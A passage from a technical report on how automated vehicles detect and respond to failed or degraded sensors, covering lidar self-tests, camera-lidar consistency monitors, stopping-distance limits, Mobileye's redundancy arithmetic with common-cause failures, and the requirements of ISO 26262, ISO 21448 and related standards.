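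A lidar behind a muddy window passes all of these checks, because it delivers complete frames on time with fewer useful points in them.

### Self-tests

Many sensors monitor their own condition. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a study of electromagnetic attacks on lidars, reproduces the list of faults that one unnamed manufacturer's lidar diagnoses in itself, and the table gives some of them.

| Fault | Condition | Checks before the alarm | What the lidar does |
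|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked window | Over 30% of the area covered | 3 in a row, 100 ms apart | Sends a warning; its data still counts as valid |
| Clock out of step | Timing off by more than 5 ms | 1, within 100 ms | Sends a warning; its data still counts as valid |
| Overheating | Above 120 °C | 5 in a row, 1 s apart | Sends a warning and stops sending points |
| Faulty laser transmitter | Pulse timing outside its limits | 1, within 100 ms | Sends a warning and stops sending points |
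| Crashed chip or broken power line | No further condition listed | Under 150 ms | Shuts down without a message |

Most of the delays are short. A blocked window takes up to 0.3 seconds to trigger the warning, and overheating takes up to 5 seconds. After a shutdown, the vehicle's computer has to detect the missing data itself, so it needs the timer even if the lidar has good self-tests.

The 30 percent threshold is more worrying because a patch of mud over a quarter of the window would not trigger a warning, even if it covered the direction of travel. Above the threshold, the lidar still labels its data as valid, and the vehicle has to decide how the warning should affect its speed. The loss of accuracy also depends on the pattern of the blockage as well as its area, since losing part of the field of view does more harm than losing scattered points.

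*VALISENS* (2025) describes a similar monitor for cameras, which sorts raw images into fault classes. As the camera's condition worsened, the mAP of an object detector fell from 65 to 54 and then to 28. A monitor that reports only "degraded" would give the same output for both drops, although they require very different responses.

Self-tests cannot detect errors that arise outside the sensor, such as a reflection from a mirrored shopfront. The lidar in the table also verifies a checksum of its stored calibration at power-on. The checksum detects corrupted calibration data, but not data that has become inaccurate because heat shifted the optics.

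### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can reveal errors that the first cannot detect in itself. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that detects when a lidar and a camera no longer line up. The monitor uses the stored positions of the two sensors to project the lidar points onto the camera image. Two small networks then turn the image and the projected points into feature maps. In training, the networks learn to produce similar features at each position when the sensors are aligned and different ones when they are not. A final network classifies the pair as aligned or misaligned.

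The monitor was tested on 4,541 frames from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, with misalignment simulated by shifting the lidar points. With shifts of 10 to 20 centimetres combined with rotations of 0.5 to 1 degree, the monitor detected 98.2 percent of the misaligned frames and raised no false alarms. Each check took 26.5 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

The false-alarm result is less reassuring than it looks because the test was short and left out the borderline frames that would be most likely to cause false alarms. At ten frames per second, its 4,541 frames amount to less than eight minutes of driving. The aligned frames in the test had errors of at most half a centimetre and 0.1 degrees, whereas the training data counted errors of up to 2 centimetres and 0.3 degrees as aligned. The monitor was also weaker at detecting a kind of fault that was not in the training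 data, catching 88 to 93 percent of errors in the camera's internal parameters, such as its focal length.

An earlier monitor in the same comparison detected 99.1 percent of the misaligned frames, but 8 percent of its alarms were false. Judging by the reported accuracy, half of the test frames seem to have been misaligned, so the monitor must have raised a false alarm on nearly 9 percent of the good frames. At ten checks per second, that is almost one false alarm every second. In normal driving nearly all frames are good, so nearly all alarms would be false.

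Requiring three alarms in a row, as the lidar manufacturer does for a blocked window, would cut false alarms to about one every two and a half minutes if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because successive frames show nearly the same scene, so an error in one frame may recur in the next. Waiting for three alarms also adds delay.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares detected objects instead of raw data. One network detects objects from camera images and another from lidar points. The monitor computes a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, and triggers a reaction if the two lists of objects inside the zone disagree by more than a threshold. A disagreement about a distant parked car therefore doesn't stop the vehicle. The evaluation was qualitative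 and used a model car in a laboratory, so it doesn't provide a detection rate for a safety case.

This design needs separate camera and lidar networks that run all the time, because a single fused network outputs only one list. The design also stops working when the depth sensor fails, because the safety requirement is that at least two sensors detect each object in the zone, and a vehicle running on cameras alone can't meet it. The delivery vehicle would lose the check on its cameras as soon as it lost depth.

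### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how much an input differs from the network's training data. Fog, dirt, sensor noise and software errors can all produce inputs unlike that data. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes a temperature is in Celsius when it is in Fahrenheit. The equivalent for the delivery vehicle would be a depth map in the wrong unit, which would probably differ enough from the training data to be detected.

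But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs. For example, a reflection may cause a false distance reading that looks like ordinary open road, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag.

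If a network is trained with modality dropout, an OOD detector fitted to the same examples, some of which lack depth, would treat a missing depth map as normal. The network can handle that input, but the vehicle may still need to slow down, so the developers can't rely on the OOD detector to report the loss.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) predicts errors from the driving conditions. Its monitor groups past images by conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast, and estimates how often the detector was wrong in each group. Engineers can read the resulting rules and put them in a safety case. The monitor can warn that a camera will perform poorly in the rain at night, but not that a lidar has broken on a clear day.

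Salvi and colleagues also describe the trade-off between safety and availability, the system's ability to do its job. A monitor that stops the delivery vehicle whenever there is any doubt makes it very safe but useless. They report that, on their driving data, their monitor improved safety more than competing monitors did while maintaining availability.

### The network's own uncertainty

Some networks, such as MambaFusion, estimate their own uncertainty and use it to weight their sensors. This takes little extra computation, but the estimates are least reliable when they are most needed. Ferreira and colleagues note that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

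*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a driving network that weights its camera and lidar features in a similar way. Its uncertainty estimates may respond only weakly to faults such as shifted colours, and they stop being informative when an input fails completely. The lidar estimate also varies over a wider range than the camera estimate under matched corruption, so the two aren't directly comparable. For a complete outage, the paper proposes a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. The simple checks above could supply the health signal.

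Weighting can still help with partial losses. Grace-BEV, described in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), adds a gate that shifts BEVFusion's weighting as the lidar data gets worse. Its lead over the original BEVFusion grew from 3.9 to 8.9 mAP points as more regions lost their lidar points. The gate's setting correlates with lidar point density, so false data of normal density would probably leave it unchanged.

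Possenti and colleagues observe that this kind of fusion masks a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. If the software that sets the speed receives no warning of the degradation, the vehicle continues at full speed with poorer perception. The developers could use the gate's setting to provide this warning, but they would first have to measure how each setting relates to the distance at which the vehicle detects people.

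### False data that looks normal

Except for comparison between sensors, all of these methods look for a symptom in the data or the sensor. A reflected lidar pulse may produce no symptom, because the points arrive on time and at normal density, and the lidar has no defect. Only a conflict with other information can reveal the error, so false data that looks normal is the hardest kind of failure to detect.

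A conflict between sensors does not show which one is wrong. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera network detects a person 12 metres ahead, but the lidar measures open space up to 30 metres. The same disagreement could occur because the lidar measured a reflection in a glass door or because the camera network mistook a poster for a person.

*FlowCalib* (2026) reports that object detection accuracy fell mainly when the lidar, rather than the camera, turned on its mount, probably because such detectors use the lidar as their reference and the camera as a supplement. Turning the lidar one way or the camera by the same angle the other way produces the same misalignment between the two sensors, so a monitor that only compares them, like that of Tahiraj and colleagues, could not distinguish the serious fault from the nearly harmless one. FlowCalib avoids this ambiguity by using the apparent motion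 of the scene to detect misalignment between the lidar and the vehicle itself.

The general problem is to find which faulty components would explain a set of test results. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents it as a graph that connects components through the tests that check them. If the only test compares the camera with the lidar, and it fails, either or both may be faulty. Adding a radar gives two more tests. If the camera disagrees with the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other, the camera is the only single fault that fits. But the lidar and the radar could both be wrong in the same way, so concluding that the camera is faulty assumes that the other two have not failed from a common cause.

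Tests over time can help detect a faulty sensor without a third sensor, according to *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020). If the wheels have moved the delivery vehicle half a metre but the lidar measures a kerb three metres closer than before, the lidar is suspect. A reflection in flat glass would pass this test because the reflected scene, like a real one, appears to stay in place as the vehicle moves.

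When the vehicle can't tell which sensor is wrong, it can brake if either one detects a person. This protects the person whichever sensor has failed, but the vehicle also brakes for every false detection by either sensor. That seems a sensible default for a slow delivery vehicle, but on a motorway, braking hard for a false detection is dangerous.

Developers need realistic faults to measure how well a system detects failed inputs. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit of 94 simulated faults for camera, lidar and radar, with a label on every affected frame, so that developers can measure detection rates and delays for each kind of fault. They have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors. They also warn that combined faults, such as a cracked lens with condensation in it, can resemble ordinary variation in the scene, and a monitor designed for single faults can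 miss them.

### The responses, and the perception each one needs

Once a vehicle has detected that a sensor input has failed, it can continue unchanged, slow down, narrow its operational design domain, hand over to a person or move to a minimal risk condition. Each of these options requires some perception that still works.

Continuing unchanged is justified if the remaining sensors meet the same requirements as the full set, which is plausible for SB-BEVFusion without its cameras but not without its lidar. It can also be justified if the remaining sensors detect people farther away than the current speed requires. For example, if a vehicle has to detect people at 20 metres to stop in time, and evidence shows that its camera-only mode reliably detects them at 30, it can continue at that speed without depth.

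Sometimes the remaining sensors can fill the gap. When the middle of three depth sensors failed in tests by Stelzer and colleagues, a walking pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. The other two sensors then widened their fields of view, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail. Changing the settings took a few milliseconds, so the system probably spent most of the time the pedestrian was invisible waiting for the missing data.

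Slowing down shortens the distance at which the vehicle has to detect people, but the cameras still have to detect them at that distance. Ferreira and colleagues describe a much simpler safeguard, in which a mobile robot compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. This rule needs no neural network, but if the laser fails, the robot loses the safeguard too.

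A vehicle narrows its ODD by restricting itself to conditions in which the remaining sensors are good enough. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, developed a method that learns such limits for a self-parking car from simulated drives with different combinations of lighting, fog, sun angle, rain and speed. At runtime, the system computes a confidence score from the measured conditions. An engineer would still have to review the learned limits, because for one combination of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a certain intensity.

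The maker of the delivery vehicle could allow it to drive day and night with a working depth sensor, but only in daylight without one. If the sensor fails at night, the vehicle is immediately outside its ODD and has to reach a safe place using only its cameras. The maker therefore also needs evidence that the vehicle can drive safely at night on cameras alone, at least for that short, slow trip.

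Handing control to a person requires someone who is available and ready. Aslam and colleagues note that highly automated vehicles, those at level 4 and above on the industry's scale of automation, need not have a driver who can take over. A remote operator might take control of the delivery vehicle by video link, but the vehicle still has to control itself while the operator works out what is happening. If the operator needs 10 seconds, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 50 metres.

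A minimal risk condition also takes time to reach. Braking in a straight line needs the least perception, and the vehicle can rely partly on the last good data from its sensors. From 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds and 40 metres, long enough for someone to step into the road. Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, but the vehicle must then detect the edge of the road, the free space and any cyclist alongside. Aslam and colleagues point out that on a fast road a safe state may not be within immediate reach, so the system has to keep operating despite the fault. A detector whose accuracy collapses without lidar, as BEVFusion's does, can support little more than stopping on the last good data.

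### How a shorter detection range limits speed

A vehicle can avoid a stationary obstacle if it can stop within the distance at which it detects it. The stopping distance *d* depends on the speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the braking deceleration *a*:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The term *vt* is the distance covered before the brakes act, and *v²/(2a)* is the distance covered while braking. Solving for the speed gives

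v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

The numbers here are illustrative and suit a car better than the delivery vehicle. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car can stop within a detection range of 100 metres from about 105 km/h, and within 50 metres from 72 km/h. Halving the range reduces the maximum speed by about a third rather than half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

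These speeds assume that the vehicle has already identified which range applies. If the input fails and the network detects nothing until the monitor detects the failure, that delay adds to the reaction time.

| Time to notice the loss | Allowed speed, 100 m range | Allowed speed, 50 m range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 105 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 100 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 1 s | 90 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 2 s | 77 km/h | 47 km/h |

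The middle column applies before anything has failed. Suppose the depth sensor gives the car a range of 100 metres, cameras alone give it 50, and the depth sensor fails just before a person comes within 100 metres. If the car is driving at 105 km/h, takes 0.3 seconds to notice the loss, and then brakes as hard as the formula assumes, it will still be moving at about 34 km/h when it reaches the person. To stop in time, it would have had to be driving at 100 km/h or less while the sensor still worked. A slow monitor lowers the safe speed of the full system as well as the fallback mode.

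The calculation also assumes that the car brakes as soon as it detects the loss, before it has detected anyone. If it instead slows gently from 100 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it is still travelling at about 93 km/h when its cameras detect the person at 50 metres. Even if it then brakes fully without further delay, it hits the person at about 46 km/h. A car travelling below 72 km/h can slow gently and still avoid the person, provided its monitor detects the loss quickly.

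At the delivery vehicle's lower speeds, the time taken to notice a failure matters even more relative to braking distance. At 18 km/h the vehicle can stop in 5 metres, and one second of unnoticed input loss doubles that to 10.

Detection range depends on the object, the light and how many misses the developers accept. Stelzer and colleagues assign each sensor a confidence range, which changes when bright sunlight interferes, and ignore data from beyond it. Such a range could serve as *d* in the formula if tests had established how reliably the vehicle detects people within it. Braking deceleration also varies. At 3 metres per second squared, as on a slippery road, a range of 50 metres allows only about 57 km/h even if the vehicle notices the loss at once. The rain that makes the road slippery may also have dirtied the sensor.

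### Switching back and forth

A sensor with an intermittent fault can make a vehicle switch repeatedly between modes. Each switch may change the speed limit and which objects the network detects, so the vehicle could alternately brake and accelerate, and the network could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next.

Engineers usually make it harder to leave the fallback mode than to enter it. The lidar in the self-test table reports a blocked window after three bad checks in a row and withdraws the warning after five clean ones. After more serious faults, such as overheating, it doesn't recover automatically. A vehicle could follow a similar rule and stay in camera-only mode until the end of the trip, or at least until it next stops.

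A rule that warns only after three bad checks in a row can miss an intermittent fault. If spray covers the lidar's window in two out of every three checks, the warning never appears. Counting bad checks over a longer period would catch this, but isolated errors would also stay in the count longer. Possenti and colleagues note that the right rule depends on whether a fault is permanent, intermittent or transient, and a monitor generally lacks this information when the fault begins.

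The vehicle must also choose which mode to switch to, and developers can analyse the options beforehand. *A Formal Approach for the Design of a Dependable Perception System* describes a method for modelling a system's sensors and algorithms and finding which configurations reach a required level of confidence. The vehicle's safety module uses the results to reconfigure the system while driving, so it does not have to work out a new combination of sensors on the road. The reliability of the analysis depends on the accuracy figures used in the model.

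### Losses in the middle of a manoeuvre

Slowing down is not always the safer response. Suppose the delivery vehicle is starting to cross a road and must travel 10 metres to clear it while cars approach at 50 km/h. At 5 metres per second, it needs 2 seconds, and an approaching car covers about 28 metres in that time. If the vehicle loses its depth sensor and slows to 2 metres per second, it needs 5 seconds, and an approaching car covers about 69 metres. The vehicle would then have to detect cars more than twice as far away, just after losing the sensor that measured their distance best. Stopping in the middle of the road would be even more dangerous.

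So the vehicle needs to decide before it enters the road, and should cross only if its camera-only mode could safely finish the crossing from any point without slowing down. If the cameras can detect approaching cars at 40 metres, that is enough in this example if the vehicle crosses at 5 metres per second, but not at 2. The maker would then have to forbid crossing at the lower speed, even while the depth input works, or choose another route. Lane changes and turns across oncoming traffic raise the same problem, since each has a stretch where the vehicle can't safely stop.

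A time limit on the fallback mode can also cause trouble. If the rule is "stop within ten seconds of losing depth", the vehicle must still avoid stopping in dangerous places, such as on a pedestrian crossing or a railway line. It can identify these places from a stored map if it can determine its own position, but a vehicle that also uses the lidar for positioning may lose depth and position at once.

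## Does a second kind of sensor count as a backup?

A second sensor is a backup for a task only if the system can do that task with either sensor alone. If the system needs both, the sensors are complementary. The delivery vehicle's cameras and lidar may back each other up for detecting a person ten metres ahead, but not for reading traffic lights, because a lidar does not measure a lamp's colour. Redundancy claims in a safety case therefore have to be specific to a task.

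Whether one sensor backs up another also depends on distance and conditions. Suppose the cameras reliably detect people up to 50 metres away by day and 20 metres at night, and the lidar detects them up to 40 metres at any hour. Each sensor backs up the other within 40 metres by day, but only within 20 metres at night. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) use the term "incomplete redundancy" in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, and want the analysis to cover sensors that overlap only partly and change with the environment.

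A backup sensor can do two jobs. If the other sensor fails, the backup may have to guide the vehicle to a safe stop. While both work, it may have to detect a person the other misses, which requires running detection separately on each sensor's data.

A network that fuses raw data outputs a single list of objects, with no separate detections from each sensor. If a reflection in the lidar data makes the network miss a person, no component produces a camera-only detection, even if the cameras recorded that person clearly. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods often assume that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements agree. Delayed or frozen data can break these assumptions before fusion begins, as can a calibration error that shifts the data while every sensor appears healthy.

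Such a network can still be a backup against losing a sensor if its developers have tested it with each input switched off. By that test, SB-BEVFusion's lidar could count as a backup for its cameras, but its cameras could not count as a backup for its lidar. BEVFusion's cameras are no backup for its lidar either.

### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, builds its driverless cars around this distinction. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one development car drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. The production design combines the two subsystems, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings.

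Mobileye's main reason is the amount of testing required. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, chief executive Amnon Shashua estimates that American drivers have one injury accident per 50,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 driverless shuttles, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours daily. Even if the fleet were ten times safer than human drivers, it would have about one injury accident a day, so Shashua wants it to be 1,000 times safer, with one perception failure per 50 million hours.

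If two subsystems fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. For both to fail together only once in 50 million hours, each can fail about once in 7,000 hours, the square root of 50 million. Showing either rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three times that many hours without a failure, which is 21,000 hours per subsystem, compared with 150 million for a single fused system. This fits Mobileye's claim that its approach cuts validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

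An earlier version of the argument appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's paper on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. Its target is one accident per billion hours, which would take a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars to test directly. Instead, developers build three subsystems from different technologies and use the majority result to determine whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that does not exist.

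Let *p* be the highest probability that any one subsystem misses a danger, or that it reports a ghost. The paper assumes that for any two subsystems

P(both err) ≤ c·p²

where *c* is a constant, equal to 1 if the errors are independent. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to ghosts, giving 6*cp*² in total. With *c* = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires *p* to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 trials. This is why the paper can propose testing each subsystem on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

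Voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. It does not work for three different estimates of where the lane runs. For these, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's 2024 technical presentation, propose three components:

- The Primary predicts the lane.
- The Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid.
- The Fallback makes its own prediction, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the Primary's.

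Suppose each component fails with probability *ε*. The result is wrong if the Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves it. It is also wrong if the Guardian rejects the Primary, rightly or wrongly, and the Fallback is wrong. Each case requires at least two failures, and the total probability is about 3*ε*², the same as for a majority vote. If *ε* is one in 1,000, the combined system fails about three times in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that their theorem assumes independent failures.

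They also argue that training one network on all the sensors wastes those that are harder to learn from. In their toy model, radar and lidar each give the right answer except in a fraction *ε* of cases, while the camera's answer is just as reliable but takes much longer to learn. A network soon learns to copy radar and lidar, so the camera matters only when those two disagree. This happens in about 2*ε* of the training examples, or one in 500 if *ε* is one in 1,000. The error therefore stays at *ε* for a very long time. The toy model does not include modality dropout, which targets the same problem.

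### What shared misses do to the arithmetic

Shashua compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But both phones are quite likely to fail together if they are exposed to a shared hazard, such as water.

Reliability engineers describe this with a factor *β*, the fraction of each channel's failures that the other channel shares. If each channel misses a dangerous object at a rate *λ* per hour, the joint rate is roughly

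βλ + λ²

The second term is simplified by treating each hour as a single trial. The first term doesn't depend on this simplification, and it soon dominates. In the table, *λ* is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The last column gives the hours of driving, with both channels running and no shared miss, needed to show with 95 percent confidence that *β* is no higher than stated.

| Shared fraction β | Joint misses per hour | Hours to demonstrate β |
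|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | Not possible |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 300 million |
| 1% | About 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If two sensor channels each miss one object in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object about once in 100 million. If one in a hundred of each channel's misses is shared, both will miss the same object about once in a million. That is about 100 times worse than the rate calculated by assuming independence, but still 100 times better than either channel alone, so a second channel can be well worth having even when that assumption is badly wrong.

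The assumption in the 2017 paper is strict even at *c* = 10, which allows joint errors ten times as often as under independence. At *p* = 10⁻⁵, it means that when one subsystem errs, another may err with it only once in 10,000 times. If 1 percent of one subsystem's errors coincided with another's, *c* would be 1,000.

The paper defends the assumption by comparing how the sensors fail. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that they make cameras miss objects and make lidar detect false ones from particles in the air. This argument is only partly convincing because fog also shortens a lidar's range, so the camera and lidar can both miss the same distant person.

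Weather can create shared misses even if the channels err independently within each kind of weather. Suppose fog covers 1 percent of driving hours, and each channel misses at 10⁻² per hour in fog and almost never otherwise. Each channel then averages 10⁻⁴ misses per hour. In fog both miss together at 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the average joint rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ expected if the channels were independent overall. The paper argues, in discussing ghosts, that a system affected by fog would make the car drive slowly. Slowing down would also make many shared misses less harmful, if the car recognises the fog.

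The object itself can also be a common cause. At night, a person in a black coat gives a camera little contrast and reflects little of a lidar's light. A shared clock, power supply, map or set of training data can also affect both channels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe automatic labelling, in which a large model and an expensive lidar produce the labels used to train other networks. If Mobileye trains both channels on such labels, both could fail to learn to detect a type of object that the labelling misses.

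How well depth sensing backs up the delivery vehicle's camera depends heavily on the sensor. Depth estimated from the camera image is not a second channel. Stereo depth adds geometry, but glare, darkness and dirt can impair it as they do the camera. A lidar shares fewer causes of failure with the camera, though a splash of mud can still cover both.

### Does redundancy shorten testing?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, test Mobileye's kind of argument. They start from German traffic, with at least 250 million kilometres driven per death. One camera frame every ten metres makes 25 billion frames. They multiply this by three for statistical confidence, by ten because they expect the public to demand more from machines than from people, and by two because perception may use only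 half of the permitted risk. Even in their best case, the result is 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost over a trillion euros to label.

Two independent subsystems would cut this to about 52 million frames. But if their errors have correlation *ρ*, the joint failure probability is approximately *ρp* + *p*², so *ρ* has the same role as *β* above. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the number is still about 37 billion frames.

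Showing that the correlation is low enough also takes data. With *N* test examples, the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. To justify squaring the miss rate *p*, that uncertainty has to fall to about *p*, which takes on the order of 1/*p*² examples, as many as testing the whole system directly. To rule out shared misses by counting, developers have to run both channels on the same data for long enough that they would have seen one.

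This undercuts the claim that tens of thousands of hours are enough, though it does not refute Mobileye's design. The missing evidence would have to come from engineering arguments about causes, or from tests that concentrate on the conditions where misses are most likely. Comparing the channels on the road would not supply it, because the channels do not disagree when both miss an object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines disagreements between two detectors object by object and relates them to the objects' attributes. That can show where one sensor would correct the other, but a safety case also needs evidence of which objects both miss, which requires an independent record of what was there.

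Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations only on small image-recognition tasks. Pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71 when they shared training images, and still 0.58 when they trained on different ones. Changing the networks' structure or starting weights hardly changed the correlation. Penalizing the networks during training for making the same mistakes lowered it below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

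Different views helped more. When five networks were given images of the same three-dimensional digits from five angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong 3 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual accuracies, this would have happened only about 0.1 percent of the time.

These toy networks got roughly a fifth to a third of the digits wrong, and the five views came from one simulated object. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, whose errors may well be less correlated. But Mobileye's arithmetic holds only if the correlation is thousands of times smaller than 0.25, and supporting that would take a measurement on real sensors.

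### Driving on with one channel

Shashua also claims that a car with separate subsystems can keep operating safely if one fails, whereas a car with fused sensors has to stop at once. But a car that continues has lost its backup, so its rate of missed dangers rises to that of the remaining subsystem.

Suppose the lidar channel fails once every 1,000 hours, and the cameras alone miss 10⁻⁴ dangers per hour. If the car keeps driving for ten hours after each lidar failure, it spends 1 percent of its time without a backup, which adds 10⁻⁶ misses per hour to its average. That is a hundred times the joint miss rate calculated by assuming the channels are independent. If the car stops within six minutes, it adds only 10⁻⁸. Separate channels therefore justify letting the car drive calmly to a safe place after the lidar fails, but not letting it continue through a normal working day.

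### Fusion, cameras alone and conflicting sensors

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses cameras, lidar and radar that cover overlapping areas. Mobileye, a rival, describes Waymo as "lidar-centric" and says Tesla relies on cameras alone, with one network trained end to end.

The best argument for fusing overlapping sensors early is that weak evidence from each can be combined. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, BEVFusion with most of its lidar points deleted scored far higher with both sensors than with either alone. A person who appears only faintly in each sensor may be missed by two separate channels but detected by a fused one. Keeping the channels separate gives up this gain but makes the safety argument simpler.

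Mobileye objects that every software update to a fused system would need hundreds of millions of hours of new validation. This seems too strong for small updates, since some of the earlier evidence should carry over, although it is hard to justify how much. Mobileye's own design has a similar problem, because an update to either channel can also change which misses the two share. Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in an article carried by MacSurfer, argued that merging the outputs of separate channels takes a lot of code, which also needs testing. A developer could keep most of the benefit of both designs by using a fused network as the main system and a separate single-sensor channel to check it.

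Supporters of camera-only driving, most famously Tesla, which removed radar from its cars, argue that extra sensors add their own errors and that conflicts between sensors can't be resolved well. Sensors do conflict, and each way of resolving a conflict has a drawback. The table assumes that every sensor misses a danger with probability *ε*, reports a danger that isn't there with the same probability, and errs independently of the others.

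| Rule | Misses a danger | Brakes for a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | ε | ε |
| Brake if either of two reports danger | ε² | 2ε |
| Brake only if both of two report danger | 2ε | ε² |
| Brake if any of three reports danger | ε³ | 3ε |
| Majority of three | 3ε² | 3ε² |

Shashua gave the same figure for the fourth rule in a 2025 talk. He said that braking whenever any of three sensors signals for it would triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. With three equally good sensors, a majority vote reduces both kinds of error, which answers the camera-only objection. But three channels cost more, and a Mobileye fact sheet proposes three levels of redundancy only in the forward direction and two elsewhere, so a majority vote could not settle a conflict to the sides or rear.

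The objection is also right when the added sensors are much worse than the camera. Suppose the camera channel misses one danger in 10,000, and the radar and lidar channels each miss one in 50. Even if their errors are independent, radar and lidar both miss the same danger once in 2,500 times, and a majority vote then overrules a correct camera. The vote would miss about four times as many dangers as the camera alone.

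Whether an added sensor helps depends on how well its channel performs alone and how demanding the task is. The delivery vehicle's lidar may be poor at telling a person from a signpost, but the simple braking-distance check that Ferreira and colleagues describe doesn't require that distinction, since the vehicle should brake for either.

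## What do the rules for automated driving require?

Most of the rules specify whether the maker of the delivery vehicle must detect that a sensor is lost or degraded, and what the vehicle must then do, but in very different amounts of detail. They don't specify whether the maker must show how well the vehicle performs without the sensor, and leave that to the safety case.

### Voluntary standards

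Makers are not legally required to follow standards from ISO and similar bodies, but approval authorities often accept compliance as evidence of good practice. Five of these standards are relevant to sensor loss.

| Standard and edition | Must the maker detect the loss? | What must the vehicle then do? | Evidence without the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition, December 2018 | Yes, if an electrical or electronic fault causes it and it could lead to harm | Reach a safe state in time | Only for the state the vehicle falls back to |
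| ISO 21448, first edition, June 2022 | Only if the maker's risk analysis calls for it | Whatever reduces the risk enough | If the loss is reasonably foreseeable |
| ISO/PAS 8800, first edition, December 2024 | Through monitoring of the AI system in use | As the safety requirements specify | If the expected inputs include the loss |
| ISO/TS 5083, first edition, 2025 | Yes | Degrade or reach a minimal risk condition | For the degraded operation the maker plans |
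| UL 4600, third edition, March 2023 | The safety case must deal with it | As argued in the safety case | For any redundancy the maker claims |

ISO 26262 treats the sensor as hardware. Under clause 7 of Part 3, developers specify how the vehicle detects faults and which safe state it then reaches. The vehicle must detect a fault and react to it within what the standard calls the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault until a hazardous event could occur if nothing intervened. The delivery vehicle's maker can lengthen this interval by lowering the speed, the same trade-off as in the stopping-distance calculation.

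The requirements get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. At ASIL D, the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, hardware failures that could directly breach a safety goal without being caught may make up at most 1 percent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware. This limit covers burnt-out receivers but not mud on the sensor's window, so a lidar could meet it without being able to detect the mud.

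This gives developers a reason to call a sensor optional. If the cameras alone are good enough, losing the depth sensor does not violate any safety goal, and the sensor may not need a high integrity level. But this argument only covers missing depth data. Developers need a separate analysis for incorrect depth data, and that analysis may well lead to stricter requirements for the same sensor.

ISO 21448 addresses the hazards of mud on a sensor. Under clause 7, the maker looks for triggering conditions, and clause 8 covers remedies, which for a dirty lidar could be a wiper, a heated window or a lower speed. Clauses 10 and 11 cover testing in known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Dirt on a delivery vehicle is foreseeable, so its maker would have to evaluate driving with a dirty lidar. The standard leaves the acceptance criteria to the maker and has no general requirement to test the system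 with each sensor switched off.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, with particular emphasis on the data used to train and test them. If the maker expects the network to receive empty depth maps in use, the test data should include them, with the same placeholder values as on the vehicle. Otherwise, the test set would not represent the expected inputs.

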